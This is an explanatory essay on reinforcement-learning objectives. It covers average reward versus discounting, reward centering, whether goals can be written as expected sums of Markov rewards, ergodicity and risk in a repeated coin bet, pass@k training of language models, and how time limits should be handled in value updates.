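Losing a finite amount of reward at the start does not change an agent's long-run average reward. Suppose a data centre's control program loses 1,000 units of reward in its first hundred steps and then runs perfectly. The loss lowers its average by 1 per step after a thousand steps, by 0.001 after a million, and by zero in the limit. But if a damaged sensor permanently lowers a rover's reward by 0.1 per step, the rover's long-run average also falls by 0.1.

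This property suits an agent that will run for a very long time and needs to make mistakes while it learns, but not one whose losses in the first hundred steps would bankrupt its owner. It also makes the average useless for tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher note that once an agent reaches an absorbing state with zero reward, its long-run average is zero, so a chess program that always wins has the same average as one that always loses.

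One refinement is to use early rewards to break ties. The bias of a policy, which Sutton and Barto call its differential value, is the expected sum of the differences between its rewards and its own average:

$$h_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \bigl(R_{t+k} - r(\pi)\bigr) \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right]$$

For example, one policy may earn 5 on the first step and 1 on every later step, while another earns 0 first and then 1 each time. Both average 1 per step, but their biases are 4 and −1. A designer who ranks policies by average first and by bias second would choose the policy that starts with 5.

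Policies with the same average reward can tie even on bias. If one policy earns 2 immediately and then nothing, and another earns 1 on each of the first two steps and then nothing, both have an average reward of 0 and a bias of 2. Discounting ranks the first policy higher, since its return of 2 is greater than the second's return of $1 + \gamma$ for every $\gamma$ below 1.

In 1962, David Blackwell proposed a criterion that settles these cases. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state for all discount factors from some critical value up to 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy. In the two-choice example, always going right is Blackwell optimal, and the critical discount factor is about 0.84. A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the average reward and has the highest bias among the policies that do so.

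The following decomposition explains why the two objectives agree near $\gamma = 1$:

$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + h_\pi(s) + \text{an error that shrinks to zero as } \gamma \to 1$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so even a small difference in average reward eventually outweighs the other terms. If two policies have the same average reward, the bias determines which has the higher value.

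In principle, a designer who wants a high average reward could therefore use a discount factor above the critical value. But that value depends on the task's transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Naik and colleagues note that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher also warn against factors too close to 1, because a computer's limited precision can then hide the smaller terms that distinguish policies with equal averages.

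### Does discounting define a best policy?

Naik and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that discounted reinforcement learning, as researchers usually define it, is not an optimisation problem for continuing tasks.

An optimal policy is usually defined as one with the highest discounted value in every state. An agent that stores a separate action for each state can always represent such a policy, but an agent that relies on a compact approximation, such as a neural network, often cannot. Of two policies it can represent, each may have the higher value in some states. The definition then ranks neither above the other, so it gives only a partial order of policies.

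In a small example of the problem, an agent alternates between states X and Y whatever it does. Its approximation does not distinguish between them, so the agent has to behave the same way in both. Action *a* earns 3 in X and 0 in Y, while action *b* earns 0 in X and 2 in Y. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are as follows:

| Policy | Discounted value in X | Discounted value in Y | Average reward |
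|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always *b* | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

Neither policy is better in both states. Mixing the actions does not help, because choosing *a* more often raises the value in X and lowers it in Y, so no policy the agent can represent meets the definition of optimal. The average reward gives each policy a single number, so it can rank them all, and *a* comes first.

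An obvious reply is that the designer can produce a single number from the discounted values too. If the agent starts in each state with a known probability, the designer can weight the values by those probabilities:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v_\gamma(s)$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. This is the expected discounted return from the start, and many papers use it as their objective. It ranks every pair of policies. If the agent in the example always starts in Y, *b* comes first with 2.67 against 2.

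Naik and colleagues reject this weighting for continuing tasks because it gives too much importance to the beginning of the agent's life. In the example, the agent leaves Y after one step and spends half its life in X, where *b* earns nothing.

They prefer to weight each state by the share of time that the agent spends there. In the example these shares are equal, so *a* scores (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 and *b* scores (1.33 + 2.67) / 2 = 2. Both scores are exactly twice the average reward. In general,

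$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\gamma(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

Sutton and Barto explain the result by following one reward in an endless sequence. The reward has weight 1 in the return from the step just before it, $\gamma$ in the return from one step earlier, $\gamma^2$ in the one before that, and so on. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every reward. Discounting therefore multiplies every policy's score by the same number and doesn't change the ranking of policies.

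A designer could also choose other weights. Naik and colleagues accept that this may be useful in some applications, but they regard it as a different problem because someone has to tell the agent which states matter.

Their argument is convincing against the state-by-state definition. The start-weighted objective is harder to dismiss because it is a well-defined optimisation problem, but whether it is the right one depends on whether the agent restarts. The equation for random restarts shows that if the agent restarts with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, maximising the discounted return from the start also maximises the average reward. This could describe a fleet of delivery robots that break down at random and begin again at the depot, but not a controller that a company installs once in a warehouse, where the starting state is just the stock on that day.

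The discount factor does not affect the ranking of policies when states are weighted by time, but it does change the policy that common algorithms are designed to find. These algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, rather than maximising the weighted score. In the two-choice example, such an algorithm goes left if the discount factor is 0.8.

Switching to average reward removes this problem but leaves another. Sutton and Barto explain that when an agent uses approximate values, a change that improves the value of one state may no longer improve the policy overall. They acknowledge that this can also happen with average rewards and in episodic tasks. With average reward, a best representable policy exists, but an algorithm that learns approximate values may still fail to find it.

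### Learning an average, and reward centering

Agents can learn to maximise average reward by trial and error. The algorithm Differential Q-learning, from *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good each action is in each state, together with an estimate $\bar{R}$ of the best average reward. After every step it calculates an error:

$$\delta = R_{t+1} - \bar{R} + \max_{a} Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)$$

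If the reward and the next state turn out better than expected, the error is positive and the algorithm raises both estimates a little. If they turn out worse, the error is negative and the algorithm lowers both estimates. In a communicating task with a finite number of states, $\bar{R}$ converges to the best possible average if the agent keeps trying every action often enough and makes its changes gradually smaller.

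The paper tests Differential Q-learning on a queue of customers waiting for ten servers. Customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on their priority, and the agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front. An agent that accepts everyone earns about 2.2 per step, because low-paying customers occupy servers that a high-paying customer may soon need. Over 80,000 steps, Differential Q-learning typically reached about 2.6, while the best possible result was close to 2.7. An older algorithm, RVI Q-learning, could also do well, but only with a suitable state and action as a reference point. The best reference points were those that an optimal policy encounters often, which one would not normally know in advance.

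Using the average reward can also improve algorithms that discount. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) propose subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward before learning from it. In their example, an agent moves through three states, A, B and C, in a fixed cycle. It earns 3 when it moves from A to B and nothing otherwise, so the average reward $r(\pi)$ is 1. The discounted values of all three states contain the same offset, $r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, which centering removes.

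| $\gamma$ | Offset | Values of A, B and C | Values after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.1, 3.9, 4.9 | 1.1, −1.1, −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1, 9.0, 10.0 | 1.1, −1.0, 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.0, 99.0, 100.0 | 1.0, −1.0, 0.0 |

The agent needs only the differences between state values to choose its actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, those differences are about 1 or 2, while the values are about 100, so a 2% error in the estimates could hide them. The offset can be much larger. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid task with an average reward of 7, which makes the offset 700 at the same discount factor.

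In the simplest version of centering, the agent keeps a running average of its rewards. Naik, Wan and colleagues tested this in a task with seven states in a row, where an agent that moved at random earned 7 for leaving the right end and 1 for leaving the left end. Over 50 runs of 50,000 steps, the estimated values approached the correct ones much faster with centering, and the advantage was greater at $\gamma = 0.99$ than at 0.9. The final error was slightly higher with centering because the running average kept changing.

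A running average is less reliable when the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced, because it measures the average reward of the policy that produced the data. For such cases, they adjusted the average with the error $\delta$, a method borrowed from Differential Q-learning. They also applied centering to Q-learning, a standard discounted algorithm, on the queuing task and found that performance no longer deteriorated as the discount factor approached 1.

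Centering also protects an algorithm against a constant added to all rewards. In a continuing task, unlike one that the agent can end, every policy receives the constant equally often, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But adding 10 to each reward raises every discounted value by 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes learning harder unless the algorithm subtracts the average reward.

Reward centering does not solve every problem with large discount factors. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) combines it with soft actor-critic, an algorithm often used for simulated robots, and trains without returning the robot to a starting position at fixed intervals. Performance still declined in some tasks when the discount factor was large.

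Other recent work extends average reward to goals that are hard to express as a reward for each step. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, start from rules about infinite runs, such as "keep returning to the charging station forever". No finite stretch of behaviour can violate this rule, since the robot can always start complying later. A finite stretch also doesn't change the average over an endless run, so average reward suits this rule well.

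Kazemi and colleagues translate such rules into rewards and prove that their algorithm finds a policy that satisfies the rules in a communicating task. The agent needs to remember how far it has progressed with the rule, but adding this memory to the state can create situations from which it cannot return. Their construction therefore lets the agent restart its record of progress without resetting the environment. They can also set a second goal, such as earning as much reward as possible among the policies that satisfy the rule.

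*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes average-reward methods as a natural choice for continuing tasks and long-running control systems, but notes that they often need substantially different techniques from discounted or episodic methods.

### Learning from an unbroken stream

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that most important tasks will not come in episodes, which would make the choice between discounting and averaging matter more. Much of the training and use of language models consists of short exchanges in which a person asks a question, the model answers, and little or nothing carries over to the next exchange. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, in a single stream that continues for months or years.

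One of their examples is a health assistant that follows a person's sleep and activity through wearable devices over many months and adapts its advice based on the results. Another is a scientific agent that works towards a long-term goal such as discovering a new material. Some of its steps may bring no immediate benefit, or even cause a temporary setback, but still contribute to later success. If the designer divided this work into short episodes and summed the rewards within each one, a step would receive no credit for a result that arrived after its episode ended.

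In 2019, Naik, Sutton and colleagues described tasks with extremely long episodes as "episodic in name only", because distant consequences cause the same difficulties in them as in tasks that never end.

The case for unbroken streams concerns which tasks agents should learn. It is compatible with either objective, but it makes the practical problems of discounting more serious. If an agent acts once a minute and should plan about a year ahead, $1/(1-\gamma)$ has to be roughly 525,600, so the discount factor must be about 0.999998. Without reward centering, the offset in every value would then be more than half a million times the average reward.

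## Whether goals can be written as an expected sum

Deadlines, discounting and averaging per step treat time differently, but all three add up rewards and take an expected value. Some goals may not fit one of these operations. Adding up rewards may not suit someone who wants exactly one cup of coffee, since two cups are not twice as good as one. A person who places a single large bet does not receive the mean of a thousand such bets, so the expected value may not reflect what that person cares about. Changing the horizon or discount factor would not help in these cases.

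Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that some reward can express even these goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions that a person's preferences must satisfy for this to be true.

### Preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a person's preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the person must also be able to rank lotteries, in which each history has a known probability. One policy is better than another if, from some number of steps onward, the person always prefers the lottery it produces. This definition covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue.

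The first four conditions on these preferences come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, even if the coin is biased.
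- Continuity: if someone ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if each history can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem justifies taking the expected value of utility, but not of money, distance or other quantities a designer can easily measure.

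Each of these conditions excludes some goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that happiness and justice may be incomparable. The completeness condition rules this out, and so does any reward function that scores both on one scale.

### When utility is a sum of rewards

Given a utility for each history, we can always define the reward for a step as the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each may depend on everything that has happened. A Markov reward, the usual kind, depends only on the latest transition, which here means one observation and one action.

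Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose that the same transition $t$ comes before either history $A$ or history $B$. In terms of utility $u$, the condition is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $t \cdot A$ is the history that starts with $t$ and continues with $A$. An earlier transition may shrink the difference between two histories by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but it may not change the difference in any other way.

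Their theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ and a transition-dependent discount $\gamma$, as in White's notation, for which

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. One direction of the proof is short. If $B$ is the empty history, with a utility of zero, and $r(t)$ is defined as the utility of $t$ alone, the first equation turns into the second.

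The condition is easiest to judge when $\gamma(t) = 1$, as in a plain sum. If a fair coin toss decides between histories $h_1$ and $h_2$, and an extra step $t$ comes before one of them, the person must not care which one, even if they like $h_1$ much more than $h_2$. Either way, each history has a probability of one half, and so does the extra step.

The coffee drinker does care. Let $h_1$ be "bring a cup", $h_2$ be "wait" and $t$ be "bring a cup".

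| Where the extra cup goes | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Before $h_1$ | Bring, bring: two cups | Wait: no cup |
| Before $h_2$ | Bring, wait: one cup | Bring: one cup |

The second lottery always gives the drinker what they want and the first never does, so no plain sum of Markov rewards expresses this goal. Discounting doesn't help either. Suppose exactly one cup has a utility of 1 and any other number has a utility of 0. Bringing a cup instead of waiting then raises utility by 1 at first but lowers it by 1 once a cup has arrived, so the discount $\gamma(t)$ would have to be −1.

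The goal of at least one cup is easier to express. It also violates the condition at $\gamma(t) = 1$, but setting the discount to zero on the step that brings the cup fixes this, because the episode then ends when the coffee arrives.

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) use a closely related condition called memorylessness, under which the past never changes how a person ranks possible futures. They consider this reasonable if the current state contains everything needed to predict the future. The coffee example shows why someone might disagree. A robot in the kitchen may predict perfectly what will happen if it makes another cup, but whether that cup is welcome depends on how many it has already delivered.

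### Tasks that no reward function expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one version of the problem, a designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable, then looks for a reward that makes exactly the acceptable ones optimal.

Suppose an agent moves between two states with the same two actions in each, and the designer wants it to use a different action in each state. It can take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so always taking action 1 is also optimal, although it fails the task. Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where a robot that knows only its position cannot tell which way it moved before.

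"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also describes a task in which an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so someone who cares about outcomes has no reason to prefer either. That seems right, but it does not address the two-state example, which Bowling and colleagues trace to a violation of their fifth condition.

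To see how often such tasks arise, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and sets whose policies differed more from each other were less likely to have one. When a suitable reward exists, a linear program can find it efficiently. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

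Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward that ranks all policies correctly. A suitable reward always exists if the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal and that policy picks a definite action in each state. They argue that this is not enough because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

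Under this stricter test, a single reward can replace several only if the designer is willing to add them with fixed weights. It cannot express the aim of maximising the worst of several scores, or of maximising one score once another has reached a required minimum.

The second aim can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected damage at 1 or less per run. Plan A makes 10 deliveries with damage of 2, and plan B makes 5 with damage of 1, so only B is allowed. Now suppose the robot stays in its depot on half of its runs under either plan. Plan A then averages 5 deliveries with damage of 1, and plan B averages 2.5 with damage of 0.5. Both are now allowed, and A is better because it makes more deliveries. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that such reversals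 arise because the limit applies to an expectation, so mixing in a safe option can make a forbidden plan permissible.

A designer might instead want to avoid injuries first and count deliveries only to break ties. This violates continuity, since no number of extra deliveries makes up for any increase in the risk of injury. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2025) drop continuity and use rewards with several components, which the agent compares in order of priority. The best policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, unlike the best policies for goals with constraints. Miura (*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, 2023) proves that rewards with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

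Risk aversion is hard to write as an expected sum even when the task has a single score. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky policy has the higher mean, 5.5, but many people would choose the safe one. Economists model this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the square root of the return, which is 2.24 for the safe policy and averages 1.66 for the risky one. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward produces a return equal to the square root of the original return on every possible trajectory. The only changes to the return that a Markov reward can reproduce are multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant.

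The last group of tasks concerns what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But the list differs between environments, so no single reward expresses the instruction for all of them.

### Adding the past to the state

Many of these examples depend on what the designer includes in the state. If the coffee robot remembers how many cups it has brought, a reward of +1 for the first cup, −1 for the second and 0 for any others expresses the goal exactly. The agent in the two-state example needs to remember the action it last took. A risk-averse agent can keep a running total of its original reward and receive, as its new reward at each step, the increase in the square root of that total.

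*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions recent work that uses a running total of reward for goals like keeping the return within a range. It compares rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same if they rank policies the same way. On this view, adding memory to the state gives the designer a richer language.

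Adding memory enlarges the state only a little if a few facts about the past are enough, but in general the reward may depend on the entire history. With ten possible transitions per step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> different histories of twenty steps. An agent that treats each history as a separate state will almost never see the same state twice, so it cannot learn from repetition. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the full history as the state, so the same plan can have a different value after a traumatic past than after an elating one. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards this general are a reasonable target for learning.

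Adding memory also fixes only violations of the fifth condition. The delivery robot with a damage limit still violates independence however much it remembers, because the limit applies to the average damage over all runs, and no single history shows whether the robot has met it.

The reward hypothesis is therefore safest for goals that one can judge run by run from a short summary of the past. Its defenders can extend it to any preferences that meet the first four conditions, but the reward may then be too complicated for the agent to learn from.

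### A bet with a high mean and a low median

The main example in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) is a bet that clearly shows the trouble with averaging. The player bets their entire wealth on each toss of a fair coin, which multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.6. Mean wealth grows by 5% per toss, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. After 100 tosses it is 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 131, times the original stake.

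But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The median player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, ends up with 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005, times the stake. Only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. More than half of the mean comes from the roughly one in 62,000 players who win at least 71 times.

Baumann and colleagues also let the player choose what share of their wealth to bet on each toss. Expected wealth is highest if the player always bets everything, but typical wealth grows fastest if they bet a quarter.

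| Share of wealth bet per toss | Mean after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 1.9 | 69% |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0% |

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) simulated ten players who always bet everything. After 1,000 tosses, all ten had almost nothing left. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, bet less recklessly but still lost money over time.

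### Many fresh starts or one long run

The same coin is a good bet if the player gets a fresh stake of, say, 100 for every toss. Each toss then wins 50 or loses 40, and the results add up instead of multiplying. After 100 tosses, the average gain is 500, and about 86% of players finish ahead. The only change is that each toss is now a separate episode, with the stake reset before the next one.

Expected return suits a designer who collects the results of many independent runs. For example, a company with 10,000 delivery robots receives an average return very close to the mean, because good and bad runs offset one another. Expected return suits a single investor less well, because each result determines how much is left to invest. Even the average of many runs can be far from the mean if rare runs contribute most of it. For example, a group of 10,000 players who bet everything would probably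 not include one with 71 wins.

A process is ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many runs at a single moment. The repeated bet is not ergodic. Baumann and colleagues point out that switching to average reward does not solve the problem, because that objective also takes an expected value, which is highest when the player bets everything.

Their other example is a robot that can make each delivery by a direct route worth 90 points or a safe one worth 80. Each direct trip carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, but a robot that keeps using it will eventually be destroyed. They present this as a case in which the average misleads, though the problem seems to be the length of the episode. The direct route has a slightly higher expected total over 22 trips, but the safe route has a higher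 one over 23 or more. A designer who sums rewards over the robot's whole working life can therefore keep expected return as the objective.

The bet is a harder case because a longer episode makes the mean even less typical, but the designer can change the reward here too. If the reward is the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth, the rewards add up and their mean reflects long-run growth. Betting everything then has an expected reward of about −0.05 per toss, and it is best for the agent to bet a quarter of its wealth. The goal is still an expected sum, so the bet is an argument against using money as the reward but doesn't refute the reward hypothesis.

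The central question of ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, is whether expected value reflects what happens over time (London Mathematical Laboratory, *Ergodicity Economics*). Its supporters want to explain people's caution by how their wealth grows over time, instead of assuming a utility function as standard economics does. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that the two approaches often agree. Maximising the growth rate of wealth is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility if wealth grows by multiplication, and the same as maximising expected wealth if it grows by addition.

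Critics think the programme claims too much. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) reads it as advice to maximise the growth rate of an investment and objects that it has produced few testable predictions. Peter Wakker, Tong Wang and Jason Doctor argue that Peters's claim to replace existing economics rests on elementary misunderstandings, according to Erasmus School of Economics' *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang*.

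Both sides accept the arithmetic of the bet but disagree about whether growth should be everyone's goal. The critics have the stronger case in reinforcement learning, because growth is one of many possible goals and a designer has to decide whether it is the right one. Someone who needs to triple their money by tomorrow, for example, may sensibly take a risk that would ruin them over a thousand days.

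### Objectives that replace the mean

Designers who want growth often don't know how rewards build on one another, so they cannot just take logarithms. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* estimates a suitable transformation from a recorded run and trains the agent on the transformed returns. PPO then learned a winning policy for the coin toss. *Beyond expected value* (2025) estimates the growth rate from recent rewards and gives the agent a weighted mixture of growth and ordinary expected return. Baumann and colleagues caution that researchers have tried these methods only on fairly simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

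A designer concerned mainly with bad runs can use a risk measure. One common choice is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst runs, for example the worst 20%. When the can-collecting robot has two decisions and a 0.9 chance of success per search, always searching has a higher expected return than always waiting. But in its worst 20% of runs, the searching robot averages −1.75 while the waiting robot still gets 2, so waiting is better by this measure.

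To use such a measure, an agent needs to know more than the mean. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the possible returns and their probabilities, but learning about risk does not by itself make an agent cautious. Rojas and Lee (2025) explain in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods still choose the action with the highest mean, and that many of these methods' theoretical guarantees depend on this.

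Developers of language models sometimes want the opposite of caution. If a program can check answers automatically, for instance by running tests on computer code, a model can make several attempts and only the best one matters. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) defines two objectives for this situation. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, and max@k is the expected value of the highest reward among them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

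$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The ranking of two models can depend on $k$. In this example, each model faces two problems equally often.

| Model | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 97% |

Ordinary training would favour A, while training for the best of ten attempts would favour B. Extra attempts don't help A because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given problem. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that training for the best of several attempts keeps a model's answers more varied and helps it solve more problems.

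*RSPO* (risk-seeking policy optimisation, 2025) shows how optimising pass@k shifts training effort towards problems the model rarely solves. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that amount. With ten attempts, this factor is about 9 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, but only 0.02 for one it solves half the time. At least one of ten attempts at the easier problem already succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, so further practice on it barely raises pass@k.

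These objectives still include an expected value. Max@k is an ordinary expected return if we treat all $k$ attempts as one episode and give a single reward for the best. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work in reinforcement learning that used simulators an agent could reset between attempts. But the larger episode makes credit assignment harder. *RSPO* describes a "hitchhiking" problem, in which training reinforces a poor answer because it appeared in the same group as a good one.

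Users who see only one answer may be worse off. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training for pass@k can lower the success rate of a single attempt. The objective gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves, and changes that help with those can make the model worse at problems it used to solve reliably.

Best-of-k training also assumes that someone can recognise the best answer. Without a reliable check, a model can use majority voting, giving the answer that occurs most often among its $k$ attempts. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also turns this approach into a training objective. A correct answer that appears in only one attempt in ten usually doesn't win the vote, but one that appears 40% of the time usually does if the wrong answers all differ.

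## Whether the time limit belongs to the task

A designer has to decide which rewards belong to a run before doing anything with them. For a chess program, the rules of chess determine this. A simulated robot learning to walk could continue forever, but the usual benchmarks stop it after 1,000 time steps and return it to the start.

An episode's time limit may be a real deadline, as in a race that lasts ten minutes. It may also be a convenience, as when a designer restarts a robot often to give it more varied practice but wants it to keep walking after training. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the two cases need different training and argued that researchers had largely overlooked this.

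### Two update targets

Many algorithms learn the value of a state by moving their estimate towards a target after every step. The target is usually the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, which stands in for the rewards the agent has not yet seen. Researchers call this bootstrapping. The two treatments differ in what the target contains when time runs out.

If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues show the agent how much time remains. After step $t$ of an episode with limit $T$, the target is

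$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends for any reason} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s',\, T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\hat{v}$ is the estimated value. The estimate takes the remaining time as a second input, so the same position can be worth less as the deadline approaches, just as it is in backward induction.

If the limit is only a convenience, the agent needs no clock, and the target is

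$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot could carry on indefinitely, so every state has a value of 100. On the last step before the limit, the target is 1 without bootstrapping and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 with it.

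In White's notation, the first treatment gives the final move a discount factor of zero and the second leaves it at $\gamma$. In the second, the agent also learns nothing from the jump back to the start. It estimates the reward that would have followed its last position, and the next episode begins separately.

### What a hidden clock does

A common mistake is to mix the two treatments by using the target $r$ at the time limit, as if the task had ended, without showing the agent how much time is left. Two situations that differ only in the time left then look identical to the agent, which Pardo and colleagues describe as a form of state aliasing. In the example above, the same position produces a target of 1 if time runs out there and 100 if it doesn't, and the estimate settles between the two.

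The value estimate that learning settles on depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for all $T$ steps, one in $T$ of its steps there ends the run, whereas if it always leaves at once, none do. Old experience therefore becomes misleading as the policy changes during training, especially for algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. In one grid task with a limit of 200 steps, performance deteriorated quickly as the store grew, but bootstrapping at the limit almost eliminated the effect.

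The Last Moment problem is a game that an agent cannot play optimally without keeping track of time. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, which gives a reward of −1 on every step. In a five-step episode, the return depends on when the agent jumps.

| Step on which the agent jumps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
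| Return | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that sees the clock learns to stay for four steps and jump on the fifth. Without a clock, it has to treat every visit to A the same way. If it always jumps, it does so on the first step and gets −3. Jumping at random also has a negative expected return, because the agent is more likely to jump early, when jumping gives the lowest return. Its best option is to stay in A, for a return of 0.

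If the five-step limit is only a convenience, staying is the right answer anyway. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stay in B is worth −100, so jumping is worth 1 − 99 = −98. The best policy therefore depends on what the designer means by the limit.

In another example, an agent moves around a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends when it reaches either corner reward or after three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99.

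When the clock is hidden, the agent learns the correct value of 49 for a cell next to the larger goal. From cells further away, about a third of moves are the last of the episode, so the learned value satisfies $v = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 \times v'$, where $v'$ is the value of the best neighbouring cell. The table compares the values this formula gives for cells closer to the larger goal with those from the other two treatments.

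| Steps to the larger goal | Clock visible, three steps left | Clock hidden | Bootstrapping at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

A goal four steps away is out of reach, so the agent with a clock stays put. The agent without a clock estimates a return of 12, sets off and loses 3 without arriving. Pardo and colleagues found that this agent always heads for the nearest goal, whether or not it has time to get there. The bootstrapping agent always heads for the larger goal, which is best if there is no real limit. The agent without a clock is therefore wrong in both cases, because it wastes moves if the deadline is real and otherwise collects only 20 when it is near the smaller goal.

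Algorithms that average complete returns instead of bootstrapping do not spread value to unreachable cells in this way, but they still cannot solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

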